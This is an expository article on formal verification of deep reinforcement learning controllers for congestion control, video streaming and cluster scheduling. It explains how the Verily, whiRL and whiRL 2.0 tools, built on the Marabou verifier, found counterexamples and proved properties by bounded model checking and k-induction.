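# Guy Katz's verification of deep reinforcement learning controllers for computer networks

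## The learned controllers and the question put to a verifier

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by software, to establish that a system always behaves as its designer requires. From 2019 a group around Guy Katz and Michael Schapira, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applied it to programs in which a neural network, rather than an engineer's rules, decides how fast a computer should send data, at what quality a video should stream or which job a computing cluster should start next. Engineers produce such networks by deep reinforcement learning (DRL). They let the network choose actions in a changing environment, usually a simulated one, and adjust it towards the choices that earn more reward. The resulting controller, or policy, maps what the system observes to its next action. These controllers often match or beat hand-written rules,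 but nobody can tell by reading their numerical weights what they will do in a situation that training did not cover.

Katz came to the problem from verification. In 2017 he, Clark Barrett of Stanford University and others had published Reluplex, an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks. Schapira works on Internet protocols and, with four coauthors, created Aurora, a DRL controller that the group later examined.

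Three papers form the core of the work, and all of them study the same three controllers. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented the tool Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* at the NetAI workshop in Beijing. To their knowledge, it was the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) followed with whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. They noted that the 2019 results had in effect been checks of a single decision, while whiRL can trace a controller through several decisions in a row. A few months later, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) presented whiRL 2.0 in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* at FMCAD, a conference on formal methods. This version added proofs that hold for runs of any length.

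### What the controllers observe and decide

In reinforcement learning, the controller observes a state *s*ₜ at each time step *t*, selects an action *a*ₜ and receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because this sum contains no rules, a designer who wants the controller never to slow down on an empty link can only penalize slowing down and hope that training produces the desired behavior. Once training stops, the weights no longer change and the controller is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another, so one can try to prove statements about its behavior.

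Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, introduced Aurora, which sets the rate at which one sender puts packets into the Internet. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue inside the network, and some never arrive. Aurora's neural network takes thirty inputs, three statistics for each of the last ten rate decisions. The latency gradient shows whether packet delays are rising or falling. The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the lowest delay so far, and the sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive, so neither ratio falls below 1. On an uncongested link, the gradient is close to 0 and both ratios are close to 1. The neural network outputs one number, and the sender speeds up if it is positive, slows down if it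 is negative, and keeps the same rate if it is zero. (Kazak and colleagues, who cite the 2018 version of the Aurora paper, call the system Custard.) Aurora is still a reference point for research on learned congestion control. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that it uses 93% of a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, a standard hand-written algorithm.

Pensieve chooses video quality. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates, and the player has to pick one before each download. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a network to choose among six, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for chunks of about four seconds. It observes the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the amount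 of video in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left and the bitrate of the last one. That makes 25 numbers. The reward follows a measure of the viewer's experience:

Σ *q*(*R*ₙ) − μ Σ *T*ₙ − Σ |*q*(*R*ₙ₊₁) − *q*(*R*ₙ)|

Here *R*ₙ is the bitrate of chunk *n*, *q* converts it into perceived quality, *T*ₙ is how long playback stalls, and the last sum penalises jumps in quality. In the simplest version, *q* is the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling subtracts as much from the score as a chunk at the highest quality adds. Mao and colleagues measured scores 12 to 25% above those of the best earlier method.

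*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepRM, the oldest of the three controllers. DeepRM assigns processor capacity and memory to jobs in a computing cluster. Its state consists mainly of image-like grids. For each resource, one grid shows what running jobs will occupy over the next 20 time steps, and further grids show what each of the first ten waiting jobs needs. The state records only the number of waiting jobs beyond those ten. The controller either schedules one of the ten or waits. At every time step, each unfinished job of length *T* reduces the reward by 1/*T*, so delaying a short job lowers the reward more than delaying a long one.

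### Verification queries

A verification query consists of the network *N*, a condition *P* on its input and a condition *Q* on its output. The verifier searches for an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) both hold. *Q* usually describes behaviour the designer does not want, so the answer SAT (for "satisfiable") comes with a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the requirement. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the requirement holds for every input that satisfies *P*.

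Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this on a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, *v*₁ and *v*₂, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that the designer wants the output to be positive for every input. *P* then imposes no restriction at all, and *Q* is "the output is at most 0". The input (1, 1) settles the question:

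- first hidden layer: ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0
- second hidden layer: ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9
- output: −2·9 = −18

The verifier returns SAT with (1, 1) as its evidence, and the claim that the output is always positive is false.

An UNSAT answer takes more work because it has to cover every input that *P* allows, and there may be infinitely many. This is possible because each ReLU either passes its sum on or returns zero. Once we fix which of these each of the four hidden neurons does, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic. At (1, 1), the upper neuron of the first layer and the lower neuron of the second pass their sums on, and the other two return zero. For every input with this pattern, the output is −6*v*₁ − 12*v*₂. But the lower neuron of the second layer passes its sum on only if 3*v*₁ + 6*v*₂ is at least 0, so the output cannot be positive.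 A query for a positive output is therefore UNSAT for all of the infinitely many inputs with this pattern.

Marabou, the verifier behind Verily and both versions of whiRL, carries out this kind of case analysis on a larger scale. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, including Katz and Barrett, 2024) describes how it works. Marabou translates the network and both conditions into constraints and pushes the input bounds forward through the layers, which often shows that a neuron can only be in one of its two cases. It then splits on the undecided neurons and abandons a branch as soon as its linear constraints contradict each other. Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex and at first supported only ReLU and maximum functions. Aurora's original network used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve, so the group trained a version with ReLUs instead, which earned similar rewards.

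The 2024 version of Marabou also handles the hyperbolic tangent, and for some kinds of query it can back an UNSAT answer with a certificate that a proof checker confirms. Without a certificate, users have to take an UNSAT answer on trust, whereas they can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample.

Testing cannot give that second answer. A test runs the controller on one input or through one simulated session, so even a long series of good results does not rule out a failure on the next input. In their conference talk, Amir and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Verification can show the absence of a behaviour, but only if somebody has written that behaviour down as *Q*, and only for the inputs that *P* describes. A controller that passes every query may still behave badly in ways that no query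 covered.

### Requirements on a controller that keeps acting

Each action a controller takes affects what it observes next, so a requirement may concern a sequence of states. A state is one complete input, which for Aurora is the thirty numbers. The group works with two classes of requirement.

A safety property holds if the system never reaches a bad state. For Aurora, one such property is that the sender must slow down under heavy packet loss. Eliyahu and colleagues define a state as bad if all ten sending ratios are at least 2 (at most half of the packets are getting through), all ten latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01, all ten latency gradients are between −0.01 and 0.01, and the controller's output is zero or positive. The combination of short delays and heavy loss is typical of a link with little buffer space, which drops surplus packets instead of queueing them.

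A liveness property requires that the system eventually reach a good state. For example, if conditions stay excellent, with no loss and almost minimal delays, Aurora should eventually raise its rate. It can hold steady for a while or slow down once without violating this property, as long as the increase eventually comes. A test that stops after an hour cannot distinguish a run in which the increase never comes from one in which it comes late, so whiRL looks for a loop of states that the controller could repeat forever.

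### Why networked systems

Verifiers of the time could cope with tens of thousands of neurons at most, and researchers mainly used them for narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to one particular image could change the label that a network gives it. Eliyahu and colleagues argue that networked systems allow more ambitious questions, in part because their controllers are small. They count 48 neurons in Aurora and 384 in Pensieve, and among the thirteen systems in their list the largest with a stated size has about 1,500. (Aurora's designers arranged the 48 in layers of 32 and 16; Amir and colleagues describe a single layer of 48.)

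The inputs also make verification easier, because engineers chose them by hand and each has a meaning. A condition such as "heavy loss but short delays" translates directly into bounds on thirty numbers, whereas no comparable bounds on pixels express "there is a pedestrian ahead". The way one decision leads to the next input is also fairly easy to describe, because most of the new input is the old history shifted by one place.

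The claim that these controllers have few, meaningful inputs holds better for Aurora and Pensieve than for DeepRM. DeepRM's hidden layer has only 20 neurons, but Mao and colleagues report 89,451 parameters, which implies 4,460 inputs for a fully connected network with eleven possible actions. They had tried more compact descriptions of the jobs, but these performed worse. Kazak and colleagues could still pose queries about DeepRM because they fixed many of the inputs in advance, which left the verifier a fairly small space to search.

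The group also argues that these controllers need verification because the usual guarantees in machine learning assume that a system will meet the same kind of conditions in use as in training, and a congestion controller will not. Aurora was trained on simulated links that carried 100 to 500 packets (roughly 1.2 to 6 megabits) per second. Internet links vary far more in speed, and routes and competing traffic change without notice. Aurora's designers found it surprisingly robust in tests from 1 to 128 megabits per second, but good test results are not a guarantee. Their paper, *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also concedes that guarantees outside the training domain "would be valuable for its adoption in practice".

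The guarantee is hard to obtain because it covers repeated decisions. Verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so in practice every known general method can take time exponential in the size of the network. With *n* neurons, each in one of two cases, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to rule out. To reason about *t* decisions in a row, the verifier needs *t* copies of the network, which raises the worst case to 2^(*t*·*n*). For Aurora, a single decision already allows 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 280 trillion, and three decisions allow 2¹⁴⁴, or roughly 2 × 10⁴³. Marabou's bounds eliminate many of these without examining them one by one, so the worst case is a poor guide to the running time of any given query. But it does explain why small controllers matter so much and why each additional step can add so much to the verification time.

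Kazak and colleagues wrote that the risk of undetected misbehaviour "must be mitigated before deep RL is built into real-world systems", and Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the demand two years later. They reason that ordinary software also has bugs, but programmers can review it line by line and divide it into modules, and neither technique works on a table of weights. Mao and colleagues had similarly conceded in the DeepRM paper that simple heuristics are often easier to explain, understand and verify. Katz's group proposes using DRL with verification as an acceptance test. A controller that fails a query goes back for more training, or its designers add a hand-written rule that overrides it in the situation that the counterexample exposed.

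## Checking a controller over a fixed number of steps

Marabou analyses a single pass through a network, but many requirements on a controller concern several decisions in a row. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step methods. Step-wise methods check one decision and ignore its consequences. They are the most mature class, and existing network verifiers can carry them out. Multi-step methods also have to model how the environment responds, which takes far more computation. The survey lists Marabou as a step-wise tool, but Verily and whiRL use it for multi-step questions by turning a question about *k* decisions of one network into a question about a single pass through a network *k* times as large.

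### Describing the controller and its environment

Besides the trained network, a whiRL user supplies a state space, a set of initial states, a transition relation and a property.

A lower and an upper bound on each input define the state space. For Aurora, the result is a thirty-dimensional box containing infinitely many states. A condition *I*(*x*) specifies the states in which a run may begin. Eliyahu and colleagues let every Aurora state be initial, since a congestion controller should cope with any state it encounters. Pensieve's runs begin with one chunk downloaded at the default bitrate (the second lowest) and zeros in the rest of the history.

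The transition relation *T*(*x*, *x*′), the hardest part to write, is true if state *x*′ may follow state *x*. State *x* determines the network's action but usually not the environment's response, so most states have many possible successors. For Aurora, the history in *x*′ must be the history in *x* shifted by one place, with three new statistics at the end. Pensieve's relation also requires the number of remaining chunks to fall by one and the last bitrate and chunk size to match the network's choice. In DeepRM, scheduling a job removes it from the queue and occupies resources, while waiting leaves the queue unchanged.

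Nobody can state exactly how the Internet will respond to a change in sending rate. When *T* cannot be exact, Eliyahu and colleagues over-approximate it by including every transition that can really happen and perhaps some that cannot. An UNSAT answer still applies to the real system, because the model contains all of the real runs. A SAT answer may be spurious. For instance, the counterexample might show a sender that slows down on an otherwise idle link and then loses more packets than before. The neural network's outputs in that run would be correct, but an engineer would have to judge whether a real link could behave that way.

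The property, finally, is a condition *B*(*x*) that marks bad states, for safety, or a condition *G*(*x*) that marks good ones, for liveness.

### Joining k copies of the network

Bounded model checking searches for violations among runs of at most *k* states. For a safety property, the query is:

∃ *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ : *I*(*x*₁) ∧ *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ (*B*(*x*₁) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*x*ₖ))

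The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A run satisfies the formula if it starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation throughout and contains at least one bad state. With *k* = 1 there are no transitions, and the query concerns a single decision.

For a liveness property, the query looks for a loop that contains no good state (¬ means "not"):

∃ *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ : *I*(*x*₁) ∧ *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*x*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*x*ₖ) ∧ (*x*ₖ = *x*₁ ∨ … ∨ *x*ₖ = *x*ₖ₋₁)

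If the last state equals an earlier one, the system can repeat the steps between them indefinitely, provided the environment keeps responding the same way. With *k* = 2, the formula describes a state that leads directly back to itself.

If Aurora alternates between two states, the ten sets of statistics in its history must also alternate, in the pattern *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on. In a loop of three states, they repeat *a*, *b*, *c*. Each set has three numbers, so the thirty inputs contain only six independent numbers in a two-state loop, nine in a three-state loop, and three when a state follows itself.

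Pensieve cannot loop at all. One of its inputs is the number of chunks left in the video, which falls with every download, so no state ever recurs and the liveness query would be UNSAT however badly the controller behaved. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore drop the loop and use a weaker condition, bounded liveness:

∃ *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ : *I*(*x*₁) ∧ *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*x*ₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*x*ₖ)

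A violation is now a run in which no state from step *l* to step *k* is good. The user chooses *l* and *k*, and so decides how many consecutive steps without a good state count as a violation.

To check any of these formulas with Marabou, whiRL combines *k* side-by-side copies of the network into one network *N*′ with *k* times as many inputs and outputs. The input condition *P* requires the first copy to receive an initial state and each later copy to receive a permitted successor of the state before it. *P* must refer to outputs as well as inputs, which Marabou allows, because the next state depends on the last action. *Q* requires that one of the copies is in a bad state, or that none is in a good one. These conditions must be linear or piecewise linear because most network verifiers could handle only such conditions.

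Eliyahu and colleagues demonstrate the construction on their small network with two inputs and one output, treating it as a controller whose inputs stay between −1 and 1. After a positive output, the environment raises both inputs by up to ½; otherwise it lowers them by up to ½. The designer wants the output to stay below 10. For *k* = 3, the joined network has six inputs and three outputs, and *Q* is the condition that at least one output is 10 or more. This query can be settled by hand. On the permitted inputs, the lower neuron of the first layer is at most 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, and the later layers add at most 1. The answer is UNSAT for every *k* because no permitted input produces an output above 9.

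For real controllers, the shared history keeps the joined query manageable. Eight copies of Aurora have 8 × 30 = 240 inputs, but neighbouring states share nine of their ten sets of statistics, so eight successive states cover only 10 + 7 = 17 different sets. Each set contains three statistics, which gives 3 × 17 = 51 independent values. In general, *k* copies have 30*k* inputs but only 3(*k* + 9) independent values. The shared history does not reduce the number of neurons, so eight copies still contain 8 × 48 = 384 ReLUs.

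Lin, He and colleagues later used the same construction in *NN4SysBench*, a benchmark suite presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, and credited Eliyahu and colleagues with the earlier use. They chained copies of retrained Aurora networks to test whether the sender eventually speeds up once conditions improve. A newer verifier, αβ-CROWN, solved these chained queries in about two to four seconds on average using a graphics processor. Marabou could not process them because it lacked support for some of the operations in the benchmarks. The properties differ from whiRL's, so the times do not show how much faster whiRL's own queries would run today.

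### What a bounded search leaves open

A search that finds no violation up to *k* does not rule out violations in longer runs. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph in which the only bad state is the fourth on its path, so the search misses the violation with *k* = 1, 2 and 3 and finds it with *k* = 4. Both teams therefore recommend starting with a small *k* and raising it as far as time allows.

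In 2019, Kazak and colleagues hoped that verifiers would be able to reuse work from smaller values of *k*, which to their knowledge nobody had yet tried for neural networks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a similar method, which saves conflicts (combinations of cases that an earlier query has ruled out) and applies them to later queries about the same network. But raising *k* enlarges the joined network, so the method does not directly provide the reuse that Kazak and colleagues wanted.

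The liveness check has a second gap because Aurora's state space is continuous. A run could go on forever without reaching a good state and without ever returning to exactly the same thirty numbers. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot detect such runs, however large *k* is.

In their conference talk, Amir and colleagues stated that with bounded model checking "we can't prove that any properties hold". This is generally true for long runs, with two exceptions. The first is a system in which every state is initial, as in Aurora. Any bad state is then already a violation at *k* = 1, so an UNSAT answer at *k* = 1 proves the safety property for runs of every length. The second is a run that has to end. A Pensieve session stops when the video does, so a search that covers all of its decisions is complete for a video of that length.

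### Verily's results in 2019

Kazak and colleagues used a laptop to check four requirements for the DeepRM controller on a cluster with ten units each of processor capacity and memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs all ten units of each for twenty steps. When half of the resources are in use and five small jobs are waiting, the controller should start one of them. When the cluster is idle and one large job is waiting, it should start that job. When the cluster is full, it should wait, whether five small jobs or five large ones are waiting.

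Only the requirement about the single large job held. Verily produced counterexamples to the other three, and the queries took a few seconds on average. The counterexamples also exposed a weakness in DeepRM's input. Its grids can represent the same level of use in many ways, a feature its designers meant for visualisation. Kazak and colleagues found that some values of seemingly irrelevant inputs could trigger a bad choice even when all other inputs stayed the same.

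Pensieve was harder to encode because throughput multiplied by download time must equal the chunk size, and Marabou could not express a product of two variables. Kazak and colleagues worked around this by fixing the download times in each query and limiting the throughputs to a realistic range for those times. They ran 160 queries for each of two requirements, at about 40 seconds per query. Because the queries covered only selected download times, they could reveal violations but not rule them out.

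Pensieve violated both requirements. The first was to choose the lowest quality when the buffer is almost empty and recent chunks have arrived slowly. The second was to choose the highest quality for the last chunk when the buffer is quite full and all recent chunks were of high quality and arrived quickly. In 55 of the counterexamples to the second requirement, Pensieve chose the lowest quality.

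Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard, their name for Aurora, could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity when the sender was alone on the link. They searched for a state in which the rate has been constant, every packet has arrived, delays have not changed, and the controller keeps the rate the same. On a link with spare capacity, the next state would be identical, so the sender would never use the rest. Verily found no such state in queries of about a minute each, even when the sending and receiving rates were allowed to differ slightly. Kazak and colleagues took this as evidence that the system was correct, but the queries only ruled out a sender that wastes capacity by holding its rate constant, and would not have detected one that keeps slowing down.

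### whiRL's results in 2021

Eliyahu and colleagues tested that case two years later, along with nine other requirements. They ran all queries on a single processor thread. As before, heavy loss means at most half of the packets arrive.

| Controller | Requirement | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 1 | Under lasting excellent conditions, eventually change the rate | No violation up to *k* = 10 | Seconds |
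| Aurora 2 | Under lasting excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violation at *k* = 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora 3 | Under heavy loss, lower the rate at once | Violation at *k* = 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora 4 | Under lasting heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation up to *k* = 8 | Seconds to hours; timeout at *k* = 9 and 10 |
| Pensieve 1 | With fast downloads, eventually leave the lowest quality | Violation at every *k* from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
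| Pensieve 2 | With slow downloads, eventually choose the lowest quality | No violation for *k* from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
| DeepRM 1 | Half-used cluster, five small jobs: start one | Named as the one that holds | Seconds |
| DeepRM 2 | Idle cluster, one large job: start it | Named as failing at *k* = 1 | Seconds |
| DeepRM 3 | Full cluster, five small jobs: wait | Violation at *k* = 1 | Seconds |
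| DeepRM 4 | Full cluster, five large jobs: wait | Violation at *k* = 1 | Seconds |

The most serious finding about Aurora is that it violates the second requirement. On a link with no loss and hardly any delay, the controller can keep cutting its rate to the lowest possible and then stay there. This is compatible with the result for the first requirement, and with Verily's result for Custard, because the sender changes its rate, but in the wrong direction. Also in 2021, Amir and colleagues reported a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate under these conditions, which contradicts the counterexample.

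Under heavy loss, Aurora can output exactly 0 and keep sending at the same rate. In the counterexample, the loss is high and fluctuates from one measurement to the next. One such decision does little harm if the next one corrects it, so the fourth requirement matters more in practice. Its queries took seconds up to *k* = 3, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. At 9 and 10, Eliyahu and colleagues stopped them after 24 hours without an answer. They conclude that the requirement holds for *k* up to 8. Since each query looks for a loop, that result rules out only loops with short repeating patterns of loss. Aurora might still hold its rate indefinitely while the loss varies irregularly.

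Verily's counterexamples with fast downloads concerned only the last chunk of a video, where a poor choice lowers the picture quality for a few seconds. The whiRL queries covered whole videos of 4(*k* + 1) seconds, from 12 to 36 seconds long. At every length tested, Pensieve could stream everything after the first chunk at the lowest quality, even though the buffer always held at least one chunk and each chunk took less time to download than to play.

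The opposite failure, in which Pensieve requests a whole video above the lowest quality despite slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer, was not found for any *k* from 2 to 8. But a run counts as a violation only if every decision in the chosen stretch is wrong, so Pensieve could still request too high a quality several times in a short video.

The group's papers disagree about which DeepRM requirement holds. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the first of their four requirements holds and the other three fail, but they describe the one that holds as starting a single large job on an idle cluster, which is the second requirement in their list. The group's 2019 paper reports that the large-job requirement held and the small-job one failed, whereas Amir and colleagues cite the small-job requirement as the one that whiRL verified. All three papers report that DeepRM can try to start jobs when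 no resources are free.

Eliyahu and colleagues ask readers to take the negative results "with a grain of salt". They had modified the networks before checking them, and some of the full systems contain hand-written rules that override the network in such situations.

### Checks during training

Eliyahu and colleagues also tried the proposed acceptance test during training, repeating the queries on Aurora over seven episodes and on Pensieve over ten. After a single episode, Aurora met its first and fourth requirements, within the limits of the search, but it failed the second and third throughout. Pensieve also showed the behaviour of its final version very early in training.

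Eliyahu and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the reward functions punish a few unwanted situations very heavily, so the network soon learns to avoid those and may never learn the rest. Pensieve's reward punishes stalling heavily. A controller that always asks for the lowest quality runs little risk of stalling, which would explain why Pensieve passes the requirement for slow downloads and fails the one for fast downloads. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth might help, but they report no experiment with a changed reward.

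Longer training did not fix any of the failed requirements in these runs. Eliyahu and colleagues also suggest that designers add the counterexamples to the training data. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) have since re-examined Aurora and Pensieve in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, and they also track how well controllers meet their requirements during training. Their requirements compare two decisions of the same controller, such as the rule that a higher loss rate should never lead to faster sending.

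## Proving properties for runs of any length

To prove properties of runs of any length, including runs that never repeat a state, whiRL 2.0 uses *k*-induction, an established model-checking technique.

### How k-induction works

For a liveness property, the *k*-induction query is:

∃ *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ : *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*x*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*x*ₖ)

This query describes any *k* consecutive non-good states anywhere in a run because, unlike whiRL's loop query, it does not require *x*₁ to be an initial state or the states to form a loop. If the answer is UNSAT, every stretch of *k* states contains a good one, so good states keep recurring however long the run lasts.

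A SAT answer is inconclusive. The good state may come one step later, in which case a larger *k* will help, or the sequence may start from a state that no real run can reach. If the model contains a loop of such unreachable, non-good states, no value of *k* will produce a proof, because repeating the loop gives a sequence of any length without a good state.

A safety proof needs two queries. The induction query looks for a sequence that enters a bad state at its last step:

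∃ *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ : *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ ¬*B*(*x*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*B*(*x*ₖ₋₁) ∧ *B*(*x*ₖ)

If this query is UNSAT, no run can meet its first bad state at position *k* or later. Bounded model checking from the initial states then covers the base case, the first *k* − 1 positions. The base case is essential because the induction query does not exclude a run that starts in a bad state. With *k* = 2, for example, the query only rules out a step from an acceptable state into a bad one.

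Since nobody knows in advance whether a property holds, whiRL 2.0 alternates between looking for a violation and looking for a proof. Starting with *k* = 1, it runs bounded model checking and stops with a counterexample if the answer is SAT. Otherwise it runs the *k*-induction query and stops with a proof if the answer is UNSAT. If neither query is decisive, it raises *k* by one and repeats both, until it reaches a time limit.

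### A worked example

An example controller observes two measurements, an older one *a* and a newer one *b*, both between 0.3 and 1. It outputs 2*a* − *b*, and a positive output is good. A run can start in any state. After each decision, *b* becomes the older measurement and the environment supplies a new one, *c*, from the same range.

With *k* = 1 there can be no loop, so bounded model checking finds nothing. The induction query finds a non-good state, (0.3, 0.8), where the output is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the search continues.

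With *k* = 2, bounded model checking searches for a non-good state that leads straight back to itself. In such a state *a* equals *b*, so the output is *a*, which is at least 0.3, and the state is good after all. The induction query searches for two non-good states in a row, (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*). The first requires *b* to be at least 2*a*, so at least 0.6. The second requires *c* to be at least 2*b*, so at least 1.2, which is outside the permitted range. The query is therefore UNSAT, and at least one of any two successive outputs is positive.

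This proof works only because the two states share the measurement *b*. If the verifier treated them as unrelated, it could use (0.3, 0.8) twice, and the query would stay SAT for every *k*. whiRL 2.0's queries rely on Aurora's shared history in the same way.

Small changes to the range of measurements change the result. If measurements could be as low as 0.2, the sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 would produce two outputs of exactly 0. The proof would then succeed only at *k* = 3, where a fourth measurement would have to be at least 1.6. If measurements could be as low as 0, the state (0, 0) would have output 0 and could repeat forever, and bounded model checking would find a violation at *k* = 2.

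### Aurora under heavy loss

Amir and colleagues used *k*-induction to prove that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if heavy loss and short delays persist. The proof succeeded at *k* = 5 and took about four and a half hours on a six-core desktop computer. Its query contains five copies of the network, with 240 ReLUs and 42 independent input values. whiRL's longest completed search used more copies, but this proof covers runs of every length, including those in which the loss varies irregularly.

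The proof shows that at least one of any five successive decisions lowers the rate if the whole ten-entry history shows heavy loss and short delays for each decision. It does not constrain the other four decisions or the size of the reduction, so it does not establish that the rate falls overall.

Aurora suits this method because it reaches good states quickly. If the goal were hundreds of steps away, *k* would have to be in the hundreds too. Mandal, Amir and colleagues faced this problem in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), with a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. They solved it with a ranking function, a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. They chose the distance between the two craft and used *k*-induction to prove that it decreases. To make verification easier, they also reduced the controller's hidden layers from 256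 neurons to 20 and the starting distance from 150 metres to 5.

### Two reports on Aurora under excellent conditions

Amir and colleagues report a second liveness proof showing that Aurora eventually raises its rate if excellent conditions persist. The proof took a few seconds and succeeded at *k* = 2. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the same requirement fails, also at *k* = 2, because Aurora can keep cutting its rate down to the minimum.

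These results cannot both be right for the same network and constraints. At *k* = 2, whiRL's counterexample is a non-good state that can follow itself. Two copies of that state in a row also satisfy the *k*-induction query, so the verifier should have returned SAT. A larger *k* would not have produced a proof either, since the state can repeat any number of times.

The two papers define the property in almost the same way. Both set all ten sending ratios to 1 and keep the latency gradients and latency ratios within a small margin of their ideal values. Eliyahu and colleagues set the margin to 0.01. Amir and colleagues call it ε and give no value, though they write that they proved the property "as formulated in" the SIGCOMM paper. If their ε was smaller than 0.01, fewer states would count as excellent, and the counterexample might not be among them.

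The networks may also have differed, and Eliyahu and colleagues warned that their results depend heavily on the training data and the length of training. One of the two encodings may also contain an error.

Each paper cites the other, but neither mentions the conflict. Amir and colleagues write only that whiRL could not verify the property, although Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a counterexample. *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems* (Amir, Schapira and Katz), a preprint from May 2021, reported the proof, and Amir and colleagues repeated it in the conference proceedings. In their talk, they listed the property with *k* = 2, which fits both the proof and the violation.

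The software release, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), includes the code and the original experiments, but its description does not address the discrepancy. One useful test would be to run the network behind the proof on whiRL's counterexample. A positive output would show that the two papers examined different networks. If the output were zero or negative and the counterexample lay within ε, the claimed proof would be wrong. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the Aurora network that Amir and colleagues studied eventually speeds up on an uncongested link.

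### Pensieve with slow downloads

Every Pensieve session ends, so Amir and colleagues treat all of its requirements as safety properties. WhiRL had found no violation of the requirement for slow downloads, and they proved a version of it at *k* = 1 in about 20 minutes. The proof covers only single decisions, because a sequence of one state contains no transitions.

The proof covers only some of the situations that could be called poor conditions. The buffer holds four seconds of video, the last chunk arrived at the second-lowest bitrate, and all eight recent chunks took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds. The number of chunks left may take any value. The proof does not cover histories in which the download times vary, and because the queries check those times in steps of 0.1 seconds, it does not cover a time of 4.05 seconds either.

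The requirement is also weaker than the one Eliyahu and colleagues used. They counted any choice above the lowest bitrate as wrong, whereas the appendix by Amir and colleagues excludes only the highest of the six bitrates. Pensieve could request the second-highest with an almost empty buffer and still pass. However, the new proof applies to each decision separately rather than to a whole stretch of them.

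### Searching for thresholds

When a controller fails a requirement, its designer may want to know which weaker requirement it meets. Eliyahu and colleagues called their choice of constants, such as the margin of 0.01, "fairly ad hoc", and suggested that a search for invariants could identify the conditions under which a property holds.

An invariant is a condition that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves. If no bad state satisfies it, then no run of any length can reach a bad state, and this proves safety without unrolling the network. No algorithm can find such conditions for every system, so Amir and colleagues propose a semi-automatic search. The user chooses an output condition and the variables to adjust, and whiRL 2.0 finds a threshold by binary search. In their talk, they describe this as a search for the "2nd best" behaviour. The method works because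 tightening a query can only remove counterexamples, so once the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT, it stays UNSAT under any tighter condition.

Algorithm 1 finds a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate in one step under excellent conditions:

1. Start with an interval of outputs from a very low value, −*M*, up to 0.
2. Ask Marabou whether the output can be at or below the midpoint.
3. If the answer is SAT, make the midpoint the new upper end. If it is UNSAT, make it the new lower end.
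4. Repeat until the interval is narrower than a chosen precision η, and return the lower end.

Aurora's output always stays above the value the search returns. The search is quick because each query halves the interval. Ten queries reduce an interval of width 100 to less than 0.1. Amir and colleagues report that the search took a few seconds but do not give the limit it found.

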